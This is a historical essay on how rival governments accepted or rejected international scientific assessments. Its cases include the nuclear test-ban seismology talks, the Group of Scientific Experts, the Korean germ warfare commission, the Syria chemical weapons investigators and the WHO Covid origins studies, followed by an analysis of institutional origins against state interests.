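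Later measurements supported the Soviet side's optimism about detecting tests more than they supported its arguments. Romney had estimated that 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would look like five-kiloton tests. By the early 1970s seismologists knew the number was about zero. Richards and Zavales reckon that the 1958 network, which nobody built, would have worked about ten times better than Washington was asking for in 1963. But British and American experiments with chemical explosives broadly supported the theory behind the American worry about muffling, although they suggested a smaller effect.

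### Why new evidence looked like bad faith

Soviet officials had not wanted the talks but agreed to them because they thought a treaty would follow. Less than five months after the experts finished, the American government announced that its tests on American soil had shown the experts' conclusions to be too optimistic. The Soviet Union could not repeat the measurements because it did not explode a nuclear device underground until 1961.

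American institutions had also given it some reason for suspicion. The Atomic Energy Commission first announced that instruments had detected the Rainier test no more than 400 kilometres away, then raised the figure to 3,700 after scientists protested.

The muffling theory caused the most anger. Soviet delegates asked why a country that wanted an agreement would spend money on ways to evade it. Albert Latter, who helped develop the theory, came to Geneva to present it. He had already argued against a ban in a book he wrote with Teller. Fedorov asked Fisk why Latter had come: "To help us finish with the testing of weapons or to prevent that?"

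Hans Bethe, an outspoken supporter of arms control, defended the theory beside Latter. His support was good evidence that the Americans had not invented it to wreck the talks, but it did not persuade the Soviets. The American delegates all gave the same technical answer, whatever they thought of a ban. Barth finds that every scientist's position matched his nationality, but he finds no record that the Americans were instructed to stress disagreement and no evidence that the Soviets were insincere. Perhaps nobody had to lie, because the data were thin enough to support either reading and people on each side readily believed the one that suited their government.

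The Americans could be just as dismissive of Soviet evidence. In March 1960 Soviet engineers exploded 660 tons of TNT underground in Kirgizia, in Central Asia, and reported seismic waves as strong as those from a five-kiloton nuclear test in Nevada. This was an early hint that Soviet rock carried signals better than Nevada rock, which would make Soviet cheating easier to detect. Latter rejected the report because it lacked confirmatory details, but Richards and Zavales think it was about right.

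In 1958, nobody had agreed on what to do if the evidence changed. The experts had no plan for collecting more data together. They also shared no standard instrument, which *Seismograph diplomacy* identifies as an obstacle to the talks. So when the Americans reopened the technical finding, the Soviets thought they were trying to renegotiate the deal.

### Haggling over inspections

The 1959 meeting ended without a joint statement. The experts attached separate Soviet, British and American views to a record of the proceedings, and the diplomats took over. In February 1960 the United States proposed banning underground tests above seismic magnitude 4.75 and inspecting about 30 per cent of unidentified events, or about twenty a year in the Soviet Union. The Soviet Union accepted the threshold, with conditions, but held that the number of inspections was a political matter, and by 1961 it was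 offering three.

American negotiators had calculated how many on-site inspections they needed from seismic data, so their number could fall as seismology improved. By 1962 better records had cut the estimate of shallow Soviet earthquakes above magnitude 4.75 from 100 a year to about 40, of which only 10 to 15 would remain unidentified. The American demand had fallen to seven inspections a year by early 1963. The number the Soviets would accept hardly changed, because they were worried about spies, and better seismology did not address that.

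The partial ban of August 1963 avoided the problem by leaving out underground tests. It did not mention inspectors or an international body, because each side could monitor the atmosphere, the oceans and space with its own instruments. During the final talks in Moscow, the American delegation tried to arrange for its only seismologist, Frank Press, to meet Soviet colleagues. The Soviet hosts replied that those colleagues were all out of town or otherwise unavailable. Over the next three decades the nuclear powers carried out more than 1,500 underground tests, about one a week.

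### A Swedish proposal

Experts continued to meet occasionally in Geneva. After a meeting in July 1973, Ola Dahlman and Hans Israelsson, two researchers at the Swedish Defence Research Establishment, concluded that such meetings would never produce anything concrete. They pushed for a permanent group with a clear mandate (Console 2025, *The GSE Story*). Sweden, which belonged to neither military bloc, took up the idea. On 22 July 1976, the UN-linked disarmament conference in Geneva created what became known as the Group of Scientific Experts.

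The group had to specify a monitoring system, including which stations it would use, how they would send their data and what data centres would do with the data. It did not have to decide whether a ban was a good idea or how many missed tests would be too many. Richards and Zavales think the test-ban debates went wrong when experts moved from measuring a network's capability to judging whether it was acceptable, which is a political question.

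Americans attended the first session, and Soviet experts joined within about a year. A Chinese expert was taking part by 1986. The group had two chairmen in twenty years, both Swedish. Ulf Ericsson was the first, and Dahlman took over in 1983. Frode Ringdal, a Norwegian, was its scientific secretary throughout.

Its leadership was not entirely neutral, however. Norway belonged to NATO, and Ringdal worked at NORSAR, a Norwegian centre with a large array of seismometers that the United States had paid for to study Soviet tests. Ringdal, Mykkeltveit and Kværna note in *NORSAR and the Nuclear Test Ban* that the founding agreement allowed NORSAR to share its data openly. This may have made NORSAR's origin easier for Soviet scientists to accept, since they could examine the recordings themselves. In 1984, when relations between the superpowers were very poor, the group sent its third report to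 the Conference on Disarmament with unanimous approval.

Dahlman (2013) stresses in *How Can Science Support a Process Towards a World Free of Nuclear Weapons?* that governments did not regard the work as a commitment to start negotiations. Eisenhower's letter had left this point unclear. According to the VCDNP's *A Group of Scientific and Technical Experts on Nuclear Disarmament Verification*, Brazil and Norway later proposed a similar group on verifying nuclear disarmament, and they describe such work as neither a substitute for disarmament nor a condition for it.

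### Trials before a treaty

By 1978 the group had a design with more than 50 stations, an international data exchange and shared data centres. It then spent years testing the design in small trials and three large ones, mostly using natural earthquakes.

| | 1984 | 1991 | 1995–2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participation | 75 stations in 37 countries | 60 stations in 34 countries | 43 primary and 90 auxiliary stations; 60 countries took part |
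| Data exchanged | Basic readings only | Readings and recorded waveforms | Continuous waveforms from the primary stations, others on request |
| Data centres | Moscow, Stockholm, Arlington (near Washington) | The same three and Canberra | Arlington only |

In the first trial, analysts read their own station's recordings and noted when each wave arrived and how strong it was. They sent these figures over the telecommunications network that weather services use. The data centres combined arrival times from many stations to locate each event, so the centres in Moscow and Arlington were working from the same figures.

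Governments were still sharing only what their own analysts had extracted from the waveforms, and an analyst could leave something out. A waveform is much harder to tamper with unnoticed, and anyone who has it can redo the analysis, which would have helped in the 1959 argument over the shadow zone. But governments did not exchange waveforms on a large scale until 1991. The Soviet Union had proposed such an exchange in August 1986, the year after Mikhail Gorbachev came to power. Governments therefore shared raw data partly because relations had improved, even if the sharing then improved them further.

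The trials also made bad news less damaging. In 1959, the discovery that a network might perform worse than expected threatened a treaty. When the 1984 trial exposed problems with equipment and standardisation, the group had more work to do, and when the 1991 trial showed that four data centres were too many, the group planned for one.

A separate dispute over a 1974 treaty shows what joint measurement could settle. The treaty limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, and many Americans suspected Soviet cheating because explosions in Kazakhstan produced such strong seismic waves. But the rock there absorbs much less of the energy than the rock under the Nevada test site, as the Soviet report from Kirgizia had hinted in 1960. In 1988 each country brought instruments to the other's test site and measured an explosion there. NORSAR estimated the size of the Soviet explosion from a type of wave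 that geology distorts less, and the result was consistent with the limit. Ringdal and two colleagues report that the controversy then disappeared, though all three have worked for NORSAR and have reason to give its method a lot of credit.

### From trial to treaty

Negotiations on a Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty began in 1994, and the UN General Assembly adopted the text on 10 September 1996 by 158 votes to 3. Its monitoring system follows the 1978 design and adds networks to detect radioactive particles and gases, as well as sound in the air and the oceans.

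The United States hosted the last trial's data centre, at an estimated cost of $30 million a year, and then gave the software to the treaty organisation in Vienna. So one of the rivals had built a central part of the international system, but by then scientists from many other countries had worked at the centre, and more than 50 nations had supplied stations, data or staff.

The treaty organisation collects and analyses the data, but member states decide for themselves whether anyone has broken the treaty, using that data and their own intelligence. A government that distrusts its rivals can therefore rely on the shared data without having to accept anyone else's verdict. By contrast, the IAEA's Board can find a state in breach of its obligations.

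Dahlman, Ringdal and Console all served in the group whose success they describe. Seismologists could not have produced the treaty by themselves, and it came only after the Cold War had ended and the nuclear powers were ready to negotiate. The group supplied a tested design, which let the negotiators finish in under three years. Governments have relied on the system since, and it detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017. The treaty is still not in force because it needs ratification by 44 named countries, and some of them, including the United States and China, have signed but not ratified it.

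## Which international assessments did rivals reject, and why?

The seismologists in Geneva designed a monitoring system and left governments to decide whether anyone had cheated. Investigating alleged germ warfare in Korea, poison gas in Syria and the origin of Covid-19 was politically riskier, because an honest answer might blame a government or show that one had lied. Each time, a government in that position turned investigators away or dismissed their findings. The Global Biodiversity Assessment of 1995 accused nobody, but governments didn't use it.

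A government can object to who set up an assessment, how the experts worked or what they concluded. It rarely admits that it dislikes the conclusion, so one has to compare its stated objection with what it knew at the time and when it began to complain.

### Germ warfare in Korea

On 22 February 1952, in the second year of the Korean War, North Korea accused the United States of dropping insects infected with plague and cholera. On 8 March China's foreign minister, Zhou Enlai, added that 448 American aircraft had scattered infected insects over north-east China in less than a week. Many people found this believable because Japan had used germ weapons in China during the Second World War and, as Weathersby points out in *Deceiving the Deceivers*, the United States had shielded the Japanese officers who developed them.

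Dean Acheson, the US Secretary of State, denied the charge and asked the International Committee of the Red Cross to investigate. According to *False Allegations of U.S. Biological Weapons Use during the Korean War* (Leitenberg, 2019), the Red Cross proposed a team of three Swiss, two Indians and a Pakistani, and gave up at the end of April after getting no direct reply from China or North Korea. Kuo Mo-jo, who headed the Chinese academy of sciences and an official peace committee, had already given the reason to the World Peace Council, the communist-dominated body that Joliot-Curie led. He said the Red Cross was not "sufficiently free from political influence". The two governments later objected to the World Health Organization (WHO) on the same grounds, because it was a UN agency. This objection had some merit, since the American-led army they were fighting flew the UN flag.

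The council agreed to set up an International Scientific Commission instead. The commission's own report (1952) said the invitations went out in Kuo's name, so one of the accusers was in effect choosing its members. Most of the scientists invited did not join. Buchanan's *The Courage of Galileo* (2001) found that the organisers had invited seven British scientists formally and ten informally, but only Joseph Needham, a Cambridge biochemist who spoke Chinese, joined. He had at first meant to serve only as a liaison officer because he knew he was no expert on germs. The other five members came from France, Italy, Sweden, Brazil and the Soviet Union. According to Leitenberg's *China's False Allegations of the Use of Biological Weapons* (2016), the Soviet member, Nikolai Zhukov-Verezhnikov, was the only bacteriologist among them and also a general in the Soviet security service.

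The commission worked in China and North Korea from June to August 1952. Its members admitted that a germ attack is very hard to prove, since perfect proof would mean forcing down an aircraft with its cargo intact and a crew willing to confess. They looked instead for incidents in which several signs occurred together:

- someone saw or heard an American aircraft;
- people then found a container, or a mass of insects or animals, on the ground;
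- the insects were unusual for the place or the season;
- a laboratory found dangerous bacteria on them;
- people nearby fell ill.

Any of these could happen by chance, but the commission argued that the combination was hard to explain as coincidence. Its most striking evidence was that 12 of 18 species of insects and spiders had appeared in large numbers an average of nine weeks before their usual season.

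Three Canadian scientists offered a simpler explanation. China had organised a huge and probably unprecedented hunt for insects, and people who search the snow that thoroughly will find things nobody noticed in earlier winters. The commission had compared the finds with what entomologists had published and remembered, not with an equally thorough search in an ordinary year.

The commission also depended almost entirely on evidence from the accusers. Chinese and Korean scientists supplied the samples and wrote up the cases, and the commission could not visit the sites of new alleged attacks. A reporter asked Needham what proof he had that the plague bacteria he had seen came from the voles in question. "None," he said. "We accepted the word of the Chinese scientists." His trust was sincere, because he had worked with Chinese scientists during the Second World War and thought Westerners dismissed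 them out of ignorance and racism. In August he and his colleagues signed a report of more than 600 pages concluding that American forces had used germ weapons.

The Soviet delegation had the UN circulate the report to member states that October, as the UN Security Council's *Note Dated 1 October 1952* (1952). Western governments attacked both the commission and its evidence. The State Department had decided in September to "concentrate on demonstrating" that the commission was not impartial, and to look for holes in its findings. Lord Cherwell, Winston Churchill's wartime scientific adviser, privately told the prime minister that the evidence was scientific nonsense, but Leitenberg notes that he did not suggest publishing his reasons. No Western government or scientific group produced a thorough rebuttal, though they could have studied insects and disease records in South Korea without China's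 permission.

The United States tried to get a different investigation. In July 1952 ten members of the Security Council voted to have the Red Cross investigate, but the Soviet Union vetoed the resolution. In April 1953 the General Assembly voted 51 to 5 for a commission from Brazil, Egypt, Pakistan, Sweden and Uruguay. None of the five had sent combat troops to Korea, which weakened the complaint about the UN's part in the war, but China and North Korea refused to help this commission too.

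### What the Soviet documents added

In January 1998 the Japanese newspaper *Sankei Shimbun* published excerpts from Soviet documents, nearly all of them from the months after Stalin's death in March 1953. In one, Vladimir Razuvaev, the Soviet ambassador to North Korea, wrote that the North Koreans, with the help of Soviet advisers, had created false plague regions, buried bodies so that they could later dig them up, and obtained plague and cholera bacteria. In another, an adviser wrote that explosions near the visiting scientists and false air raid alarms in Pyongyang were used to frighten them into leaving. On 2 May 1953 the Soviet leadership drafted a message telling Mao Zedong that "the accusations against the Americans were fictitious."

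These papers warrant caution. Someone copied them by hand in a Moscow archive, and the historians who first published them in English had not seen the originals. The statements come from officials whom Lavrenti Beria, a former head of the secret police, was using against a rival. Weathersby notes that Soviet security officials routinely obtained false testimony, but she finds the documents credible because their details match other records and because Moscow acted on them by dropping its campaign. Leitenberg reports that three former Soviet officials later vouched for them, and that a Russian archive published the full text of one in 2010.

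A Chinese source now supports them. Wu Zhili, who had directed the Chinese army's health service in Korea, left a memoir that a Chinese journal published in 2013, after his death. His laboratory had found no plague or cholera, and he called the affair a "false alarm". On the other side, the historians Stephen Endicott and Edward Hagerman defended the commission in a 1998 book but conceded that they had found no direct evidence of attacks in the American archives. China and North Korea still maintain the charge.

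It is less clear whether the accusers believed their own claims in the spring of 1952. Chinese commanders may have made the first reports in good faith, since they feared a germ attack and disease was spreading. But Wu recalled a telegram in which the party leadership said that the enemy had not used germ weapons and that China could still take advantage of the scare. Before North Korea asked for their advice, Soviet officials were also looking for legal grounds to keep the Red Cross out. China and North Korea objected to the Red Cross's origin, but they were probably at least as worried about what it would find.

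Western critics objected to the commission's origin and procedure, although Washington had denied the charge before the commission existed and would have rejected the same finding from anyone. In this case, the commission's origin was a good guide to the quality of its work, because its founders also controlled what it saw. Having members from six countries did not help, since they all examined the same samples. The IAEA's practice of sending samples to laboratories in rival countries would not have helped either if someone had planted the bacteria before the scientists arrived.

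### A thousand pages that governments had not asked for

The Global Biodiversity Assessment had none of these faults. The UN Environment Programme commissioned it from reputable scientists, who worked on it from 1993 to 1995. But its main readers, the governments in the 1992 Convention on Biological Diversity, first met to decide what they wanted to know in late 1994, when the work was well under way. The convention also provided for its own scientific advisory body, whose agenda those governments controlled. Like the Advisory Group on Greenhouse Gases, the assessment had good scientists but no government backing.

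Governments objected, mostly by silence, to UNEP and the scientists having chosen the questions, though they did not dispute the findings. Developing countries had particular reason to be wary because they have most of the world's species. Many worried that a global scientific body would help rich countries tell them how to manage their forests, and they cared more about who would profit from their plants and genes. This is strong evidence that an assessment's origin can matter by itself, since no government stood to be blamed for anything. It is weaker evidence about military rivals, because the main division was between rich and poor countries.

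A second attempt began in 2005, when France backed calls for an "IPCC for biodiversity". The idea was controversial, and its early supporters had little power. Governments negotiated for years over what the body would do, and 94 of them founded the Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services (IPBES) in April 2012. Member governments decide which assessments to commission and approve the summaries line by line. The expert panel has the same number of members from each of the UN's five regions, which addressed the complaint that Northern scientists would run IPBES. The United States and China both joined.

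In 2019 governments approved the platform's first global assessment, which warned that about a million species face extinction. They had accepted some responsibility for the text, which they had not done in 1995.

The new procedures may not explain why governments received the two bodies differently, because 17 years separated them. In that time the evidence of biodiversity loss had grown, and some governments may have changed their minds about what they wanted from a biodiversity treaty. Governments also negotiated for years before founding IPBES, so they probably founded it only once they were willing to use it. The founding arrangements did not bind them to it, and the American memorandum of January 2026 that ordered a withdrawal from the IPCC also listed IPBES.

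### Chemical weapons in Syria

In August 2015 the UN Security Council voted unanimously to create the Joint Investigative Mechanism, run jointly by the UN and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the treaty banning those weapons. OPCW teams were already establishing whether chemical attacks had taken place in Syria's civil war. The new investigators' job was to identify who had carried them out. Russia, the Syrian government's main ally, supported the mechanism and kept some control over it, because the mandate lasted only a year at a time and Russia could veto any renewal.

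In 2016 the investigators blamed the Syrian government for several chlorine attacks and the Islamic State group for one mustard gas attack. The Council still renewed their mandate, so Russia was evidently willing to tolerate some unwelcome findings.

On 4 April 2017 an attack with the nerve agent sarin killed dozens of people in Khan Sheikhoun, a rebel-held Syrian town. The investigators were due to report on it by 26 October. Two days before they did, the United States called a vote on renewing their mandate. The UN recorded 11 votes in favour, two against (Russia and Bolivia) and two abstentions (China and Kazakhstan), and Russia's vote vetoed the resolution. China Daily's *Security Council fails to adopt US-drafted resolution on chemical attacks probe* (2017) reports Russia's argument that the Council should read the report before deciding the investigators' future. That was reasonable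 on its face, but waiting would also have let Russia judge the investigators by their verdict, which the Americans presumably wanted to prevent by voting early.

The report blamed the Syrian government. At a press conference on 2 November, Russian officials rejected the findings' legitimacy and demanded substantial reform of the process, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russian Vetoes End Syria CW Probe*. One of their complaints was that the investigators had never gone to Khan Sheikhoun and had relied on samples that other people collected.

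This was a serious criticism, and it also applies to the Korean commission. But the investigators had evidence that did not depend on the rebels' word. Impurities in the sarin matched those in a chemical ingredient from the Syrian government's declared stockpile. To account for the match without blaming the Syrian government, Russia would have had to suppose that someone else had obtained Syria's materials or copied its production method.

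On 16 November Russia vetoed an American draft, and the Council voted down a rival text. The next day Japan proposed extending the investigators' mandate by 30 days while members kept negotiating. Russia vetoed that too, according to *Security Council fails at fresh attempt to renew panel* (2017), and the mandate expired the same day. China abstained on all three texts that Russia vetoed.

Russia said it objected to the procedure. It had voted to create the investigating body, so it was poorly placed to object to its origin. But Russia also refused a 30-day extension that would have left time to discuss reforms, which suggests that it mainly wanted to end the investigators' work. The sarin finding may have been harder for Russia to accept than the earlier ones because in 2013 it had helped arrange the deal under which Syria promised to give up its chemical weapons. The finding also made the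 US missile strike on a Syrian air base, three days after the attack, look better justified.

Western governments then took the question to the OPCW, where no state has a veto. On 27 June 2018 its members voted by 82 to 24 for a British proposal that the organisation itself should identify the perpetrators in Syria. Russia voted against, arguing that this went beyond the chemical weapons treaty and intruded on the Security Council's powers. The new Investigation and Identification Team reported in April 2020 that it had reasonable grounds to believe that the Syrian air force had used sarin and chlorine at Ltamenah in March 2017. Russia rejected that finding as well. This time its objection to the team's origin had some substance, since its opponents had created the team by outvoting it. But Russia had prompted them to do so by closing an earlier body that it had helped to design.

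### The origin of Covid-19

China also agreed to an investigation at first. In May 2020 it joined the other WHO members in asking the organisation to find the source of the virus that causes Covid-19, and it then negotiated the terms. The joint team had 17 Chinese and 17 international experts, and the Chinese side did most of the early research. The foreign members spent about a month in Wuhan, where doctors had identified the first cases, in January and February 2021.

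The team published its findings that March. It judged that the virus had most likely passed from an animal to people through another species. It called an escape from a Chinese laboratory "extremely unlikely" but thought it "possible" that frozen imports had brought the virus into China, an explanation that suited Beijing.

China's critics were the first to object, with the United States, Japan, Britain and ten other countries issuing a joint statement criticising the study, according to Fortune (2021). They complained mainly about delays and the lack of access to original data and samples. The WHO's own director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, said he did not believe the assessment had been "extensive enough". China had a great deal of control over the study it had consented to, and that control made the result hard for others to accept.

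In July 2021 Tedros proposed a second phase that would include audits of laboratories in Wuhan. Within a week Zeng Yixin, a deputy head of China's National Health Commission, said China could not accept the plan. Chinese officials said that the first study had already dealt with the laboratory question and that investigators should now look in other countries. They also complained that WHO staff had drawn up the plan without member states' agreement, but they raised this objection only when the procedure might produce a different answer. Some American politicians were already demanding that China pay for the pandemic, so a finding against a Wuhan laboratory could have been very expensive.

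Russia and China each consented to an inquiry while its outcome was open and they had some control over how it would proceed. Each stopped cooperating once a finding had blamed its own side or might soon do so, though the founding arrangements had not changed. Russia was rejecting a verdict, while China was refusing an audit that might have cleared it.

In October 2021 the WHO tried again with a different kind of body, an advisory group of independent experts from many countries. The group published *Independent assessment of the origins of SARS-CoV-2* on 27 June 2025. In a later *Nature* article, reproduced in the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *COVID's origins*, 23 of the 27 original members wrote that most of the peer-reviewed evidence points to an animal source, but that nobody can be certain without more data. The group did not fully agree, and Global News reports that one member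 resigned and three asked to have their names removed from the report.

CIDRAP's *WHO adds XFG to SARS-CoV-2 variants under monitoring* quotes Tedros on what China had withheld despite repeated requests: hundreds of genetic sequences of the virus from early patients, more detail on the animals sold in Wuhan's markets, and information about the work and safety conditions in the city's laboratories. Other governments had also not given the WHO the intelligence reports it requested on the pandemic's origin. So the more independent group had less cooperation from China than the joint team of 2021, and it could not send inspectors or demand records. A government that holds the evidence can keep such a body's report inconclusive by withholding it, so it doesn't need to reject the report.

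The United States and China both took public positions before the experts reported. In April 2025 the White House published a web page declaring that the virus that causes COVID-19 had come from a Wuhan laboratory. Less than two weeks later the Chinese government published a white paper suggesting that it might have emerged in the United States.

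## How much of the pattern is due to origins rather than interests?

Washington and Beijing had each published an answer on the origin of Covid-19, and probably no founder or panel of experts could have made either government withdraw its answer. If every case were like that one, institutional origins would hardly matter. The table compares the historical cases, and its third column shows when the government whose trust was in doubt became involved.

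| Body | Founder | Rival's entry | Job | Blamed a government? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korean germ warfare commission, 1952 | World Peace Council, with China | Never (US) | Investigation | Yes | Western governments rejected it |
| CERN, 1954 | Twelve European states | Never as a full member (Soviet Union) | Joint research | No | Exchanges between the blocs |
| UN radiation committee, 1955 | UN General Assembly | At founding | Summary of evidence | No | Both superpowers accepted its reports |
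| IAEA safeguards, 1957 | US and allies, then twelve states | At founding (Soviet Union) | Inspection | Yes | Soviet support from 1963; Iran has shut inspectors out of bombed sites since 2025 |
| Pugwash, 1957 | Mostly Western scientists | At founding (Soviet Union) | Dialogue | No | Possible influence on test-ban talks |
| Geneva test-ban experts, 1958 | US and Soviet governments | At founding | Network design | No | Agreed, then split in 1959 |
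| IIASA, 1972 | US, Soviet Union and ten others | At founding | Joint research | No | US government left in 1982, returned in 1992 |
| Group of Scientific Experts, 1976 | Disarmament conference, on Sweden's proposal | Later, within about a year (Soviet Union) | Network design | No | Basis of today's test-ban monitoring |
| Advisory Group on Greenhouse Gases, 1986 | Two UN agencies and a science federation | Never as governments | Summary of evidence | No | Governments mostly ignored it |
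| IPCC, 1988 | Two UN agencies, on a largely American design | At founding (Soviet Union) | Summary of evidence | No | Governments accepted it; US ordered withdrawal in 2026 |
| Global Biodiversity Assessment, 1993 | UN Environment Programme | Never as governments | Summary of evidence | No | Governments mostly ignored it |
| IPBES, 2012 | 94 governments | At or near founding | Summary of evidence | No | Governments approved its reports; US ordered withdrawal in 2026 |
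| Syria investigators, 2015 | UN Security Council | At founding (Russia) | Investigation | Yes | Russia vetoed their renewal |
| WHO–China Covid study, 2021 | WHO members | At founding (China) | Investigation | No, but a next phase might have | US and allies criticised it; China refused the next phase |

Anyone who fills in such a table already knows how each case turned out, and some entries could be coded differently. For example, the Soviet Union entered the IAEA "at founding" if founding means the 1956 statute, but "later" if it means the draft that eight other states had already written.

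Two patterns hold under most ways of classifying the cases. When a body blamed a government, or might soon have done so, that government or its protector either stayed away or eventually stopped cooperating. When a body accused nobody, governments mostly went along, and they had no part in setting up the two assessments they ignored. The Geneva experts are harder to classify. Both governments had sent them and they accused nobody, but the stakes were still high because their finding bore on whether each side would have to stop testing bombs.

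Interests therefore seem to dominate when there is someone to blame, and the effect of origins is easier to see when there isn't. Fourteen cases are too few to support much more than that, because three kinds of entry, six jobs and the presence or absence of blame make 36 combinations, most of which have no example.

### Similar interests, different origins

The Advisory Group and the IPCC shared two sponsors and a body of evidence, and Bolin was a leading member of both. The obvious reason governments listened only to the IPCC is that they belonged to it and not to the Advisory Group.

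Agrawala thinks the science was already strong enough when the Advisory Group began. By 1985 the evidence on climate change was probably at least as strong as the evidence on ozone when governments signed the Vienna Convention, and probably much stronger than the evidence on acid rain when they signed a treaty about it in 1979. So better science would not have saved the Advisory Group. The comparison also helps the sceptic, though, because influential governments pushed for treaties on ozone and acid rain but not on climate change.

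The Advisory Group also lacked money, a clear mandate and the backing of a great power. The IPCC had the backing of the United States, which was the largest funder of the UN system and had a lot of influence at both sponsoring agencies. Any of these differences could explain part of the result.

American interests also shaped the IPCC's origin. Skodvin, in *Origin and Design*, thinks Washington probably wanted an intergovernmental panel to gain more control over decisions about cutting emissions. In 1988 there was no political forum for climate negotiations, so that discussion took place in the IPCC's third working group, which an American chaired. American officials reportedly used the position to argue that their domestic efforts were working and that nothing further was urgent. Writing the rules made the panel safer for the United States, its main designer, but this does little to explain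 why a rival would trust it.

The Soviet refusal to rely on Euratom alone in West Germany is a closer comparison, because Moscow accepted the IAEA, on whose Board it sat, for the same plants. Wanting a seat on the Board is itself an interest, but a sceptic who makes this objection concedes that a state's interests include the origins of the body it relies on.

### One origin, changing participation

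A fixed origin can't by itself explain why a government changes its mind about an institution, so cases where this happens are bound to favour interests as the explanation. They can still show what a government can do with an institution once the government's interests have changed.

The changes that preceded the Soviet vote of 1963 all happened outside the IAEA: the Cuban missile crisis, the break with China and the growth of West German industry. According to work that Hatz reviews, the Non-Proliferation Treaty similarly became possible only when the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop other countries getting the bomb. But the Soviet Union already had a permanent place on the agency's Board, so it could change its policy by voting differently, whereas a government outside the agency would have had to negotiate its way in.

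The American departure from IIASA, the East–West research institute near Vienna, is harder to explain by the institute's origin. Representatives of the Soviet Union, the United States and ten other countries signed its charter in London in October 1972, according to Vindobona's *Cold War Founded Research Institute Near Vienna Continues to Address Global Challenges* (2022). The environmental scientist Donella Meadows put the annual American contribution at $2.3 million, the same as the Soviet one.

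The Reagan administration still withdrew from IIASA. The National Science Foundation's *U.S. Withdrawal from IIASA* (1981), a memorandum from its director to the Secretary of State, gives tight budgets and other priorities as the reasons for ending support after 1982. It also mentions a classified memorandum about the withdrawal, written three weeks earlier, so money was probably not the only reason. Meadows recalled hearing that the institute sheltered Soviet spies, a charge she found laughable. She also said Reagan persuaded Margaret Thatcher to withdraw Britain.

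The United States set conditions for its return to the institute. In December 1989, a month after the Berlin Wall opened, President George H. W. Bush decided that the institute's research should turn towards American concerns, especially global environmental change, according to a grant record on Grantome, a database of research funding. In a memorandum, his national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, told agencies to negotiate a restructuring of the institute during 1990, including its mandate, programmes and funding. The institute's council adopted a ten-year plan in June 1991, and the US government resumed full funding in 1992, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *International Institute of Applied Systems Analysis*. Both the Cold War and the research programme had therefore changed before the money returned. The timing suggests that the political change came first,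 but the US government evidently still cared about the terms.

The investigators' rules had likewise not changed when Russia vetoed the Syria investigation in 2017, but the finding had probably become more damaging to Russia.

Cooperation can still break down under an agreement that two rivals write by themselves. New START, the treaty on American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons that took effect in 2011, let each country inspect the other and set up a joint commission that decided by consensus. Wasil and colleagues describe how Russia halted inspections in August 2022 and suspended its participation the following February, citing Western support for Ukraine. Both governments said they would keep to the warhead limits, but they had lost much of their ability to check each other's compliance.

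Founding rules affected how much damage a departing government could do. Russia could end the Syria investigation by vetoing its renewal, whereas American scientists stayed in IIASA with private funding and the IPCC can write its reports without American delegates. A veto makes it safer for a rival to join a body but also lets that rival shut it down.

### The selection effect

If states join only the bodies that will require little of them, a good record of cooperation is poor evidence that the body produced it. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) made this argument about treaties in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* They were answering scholars who had noticed that states mostly keep their agreements without much threat of punishment and concluded that punishment matters little.

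Downs and his co-authors imagine a school board member who wants to cut spending on music. She goes to fifteen concerts in her own district, where the orchestras now rehearse 75 per cent less than before, and fifteen in a district that has cut nothing. Both sets of orchestras make few mistakes, so she concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money, without considering that her own orchestras may have switched to easier music. Governments similarly choose their treaties, avoiding the ones they expect to break.

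To allow for this, the three authors measure a treaty's depth, meaning how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. Their model has two countries that charge each other tariffs of 100 per cent and agree to cut them. Each does better if both cut, but each can gain for a while by cheating. If it does, the other goes back to high tariffs for *n* periods. Call the gain from cheating *G*, and the benefit the cheat loses in each period of punishment *L*. The threat works if:

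G ≤ L × (d + d² + … + dⁿ)

Here *d* is how much a country values the next period compared with this one. At the model's value of 0.95, two periods of punishment deter any gain up to about 1.85 times *L*, and permanent punishment deters any gain up to 19 times *L*. As the cuts get deeper, *G* grows faster than *L*. In the model, two periods of punishment are enough to protect a 5 per cent cut, but even permanent punishment can't protect a cut of more than about 37 per cent.

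They then look for deep treaties that states kept without strong enforcement, and find few. The SALT II arms agreement of 1979 let the number of nuclear weapons grow by 50 to 70 per cent. Countries made most of their cuts in ozone-destroying chemicals before the Montreal Protocol was ratified. The arms treaties at the end of the Cold War were deeper, but the Soviet system was collapsing, so it is hard to say what Moscow would have done without them.

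Assessments also differ in depth. The superpowers could accept the UN radiation committee's figures without giving anything up, while an audit of Wuhan's laboratories might have been very damaging to China. Perhaps jointly founded assessments look successful because governments mostly set them up on undemanding subjects. Assessments don't oblige anyone to act, so the comparison with treaties is loose, but the bias should run in the same direction.

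Power is a further difficulty. Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal, in *The Rational Design of International Institutions*, report the realist view that institutions do little more than reflect the power of states. They think this goes too far, but it fits the Soviet decision to join the IAEA, which Washington was going to create anyway. A state that appears to trust a body may instead be afraid of leaving it to a competitor.

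The well-known cases are also a biased sample. WMO set up a panel of experts on climate change in 1974 and another, at the UN General Assembly's request, in 1975. Agrawala mentions them as forerunners of the Advisory Group, but few people now remember either. Writers on AI keep returning to the survivors, and Hatz found 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history alone. Studying only survivors can make any feature they share look like the reason they survived. The Advisory Group, for example, failed even though a Soviet scientist sat on it from its first day.

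Given these objections, counting successes won't settle the question. But selection doesn't explain the Soviet record at the IAEA very well. The Soviet Union opposed the agency's safeguards when it joined and voted against them for years, so it can't have joined because it already intended to cooperate on inspection.

States that intend to cooperate also have to choose an institution. Koremenos and colleagues give the example of patents and copyright, which a UN agency already covered. The countries that produce most patents were willing to cooperate from the start, but they took the subject to the World Trade Organization instead because it was better at enforcing rules.

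### Why early rules last

Koremenos and colleagues reconcile origins with interests by arguing that states design institutions to serve their own goals. They write that "States fight over institutional design because it affects outcomes." The rules are hard to change later. Japan and Germany still have no permanent seat on the UN Security Council because they have been unable to reverse a decision the wartime allies made in 1944–45. An institution's origin thus partly reflects what its founders wanted at the time, and its rules bind states whose interests and power have since changed.

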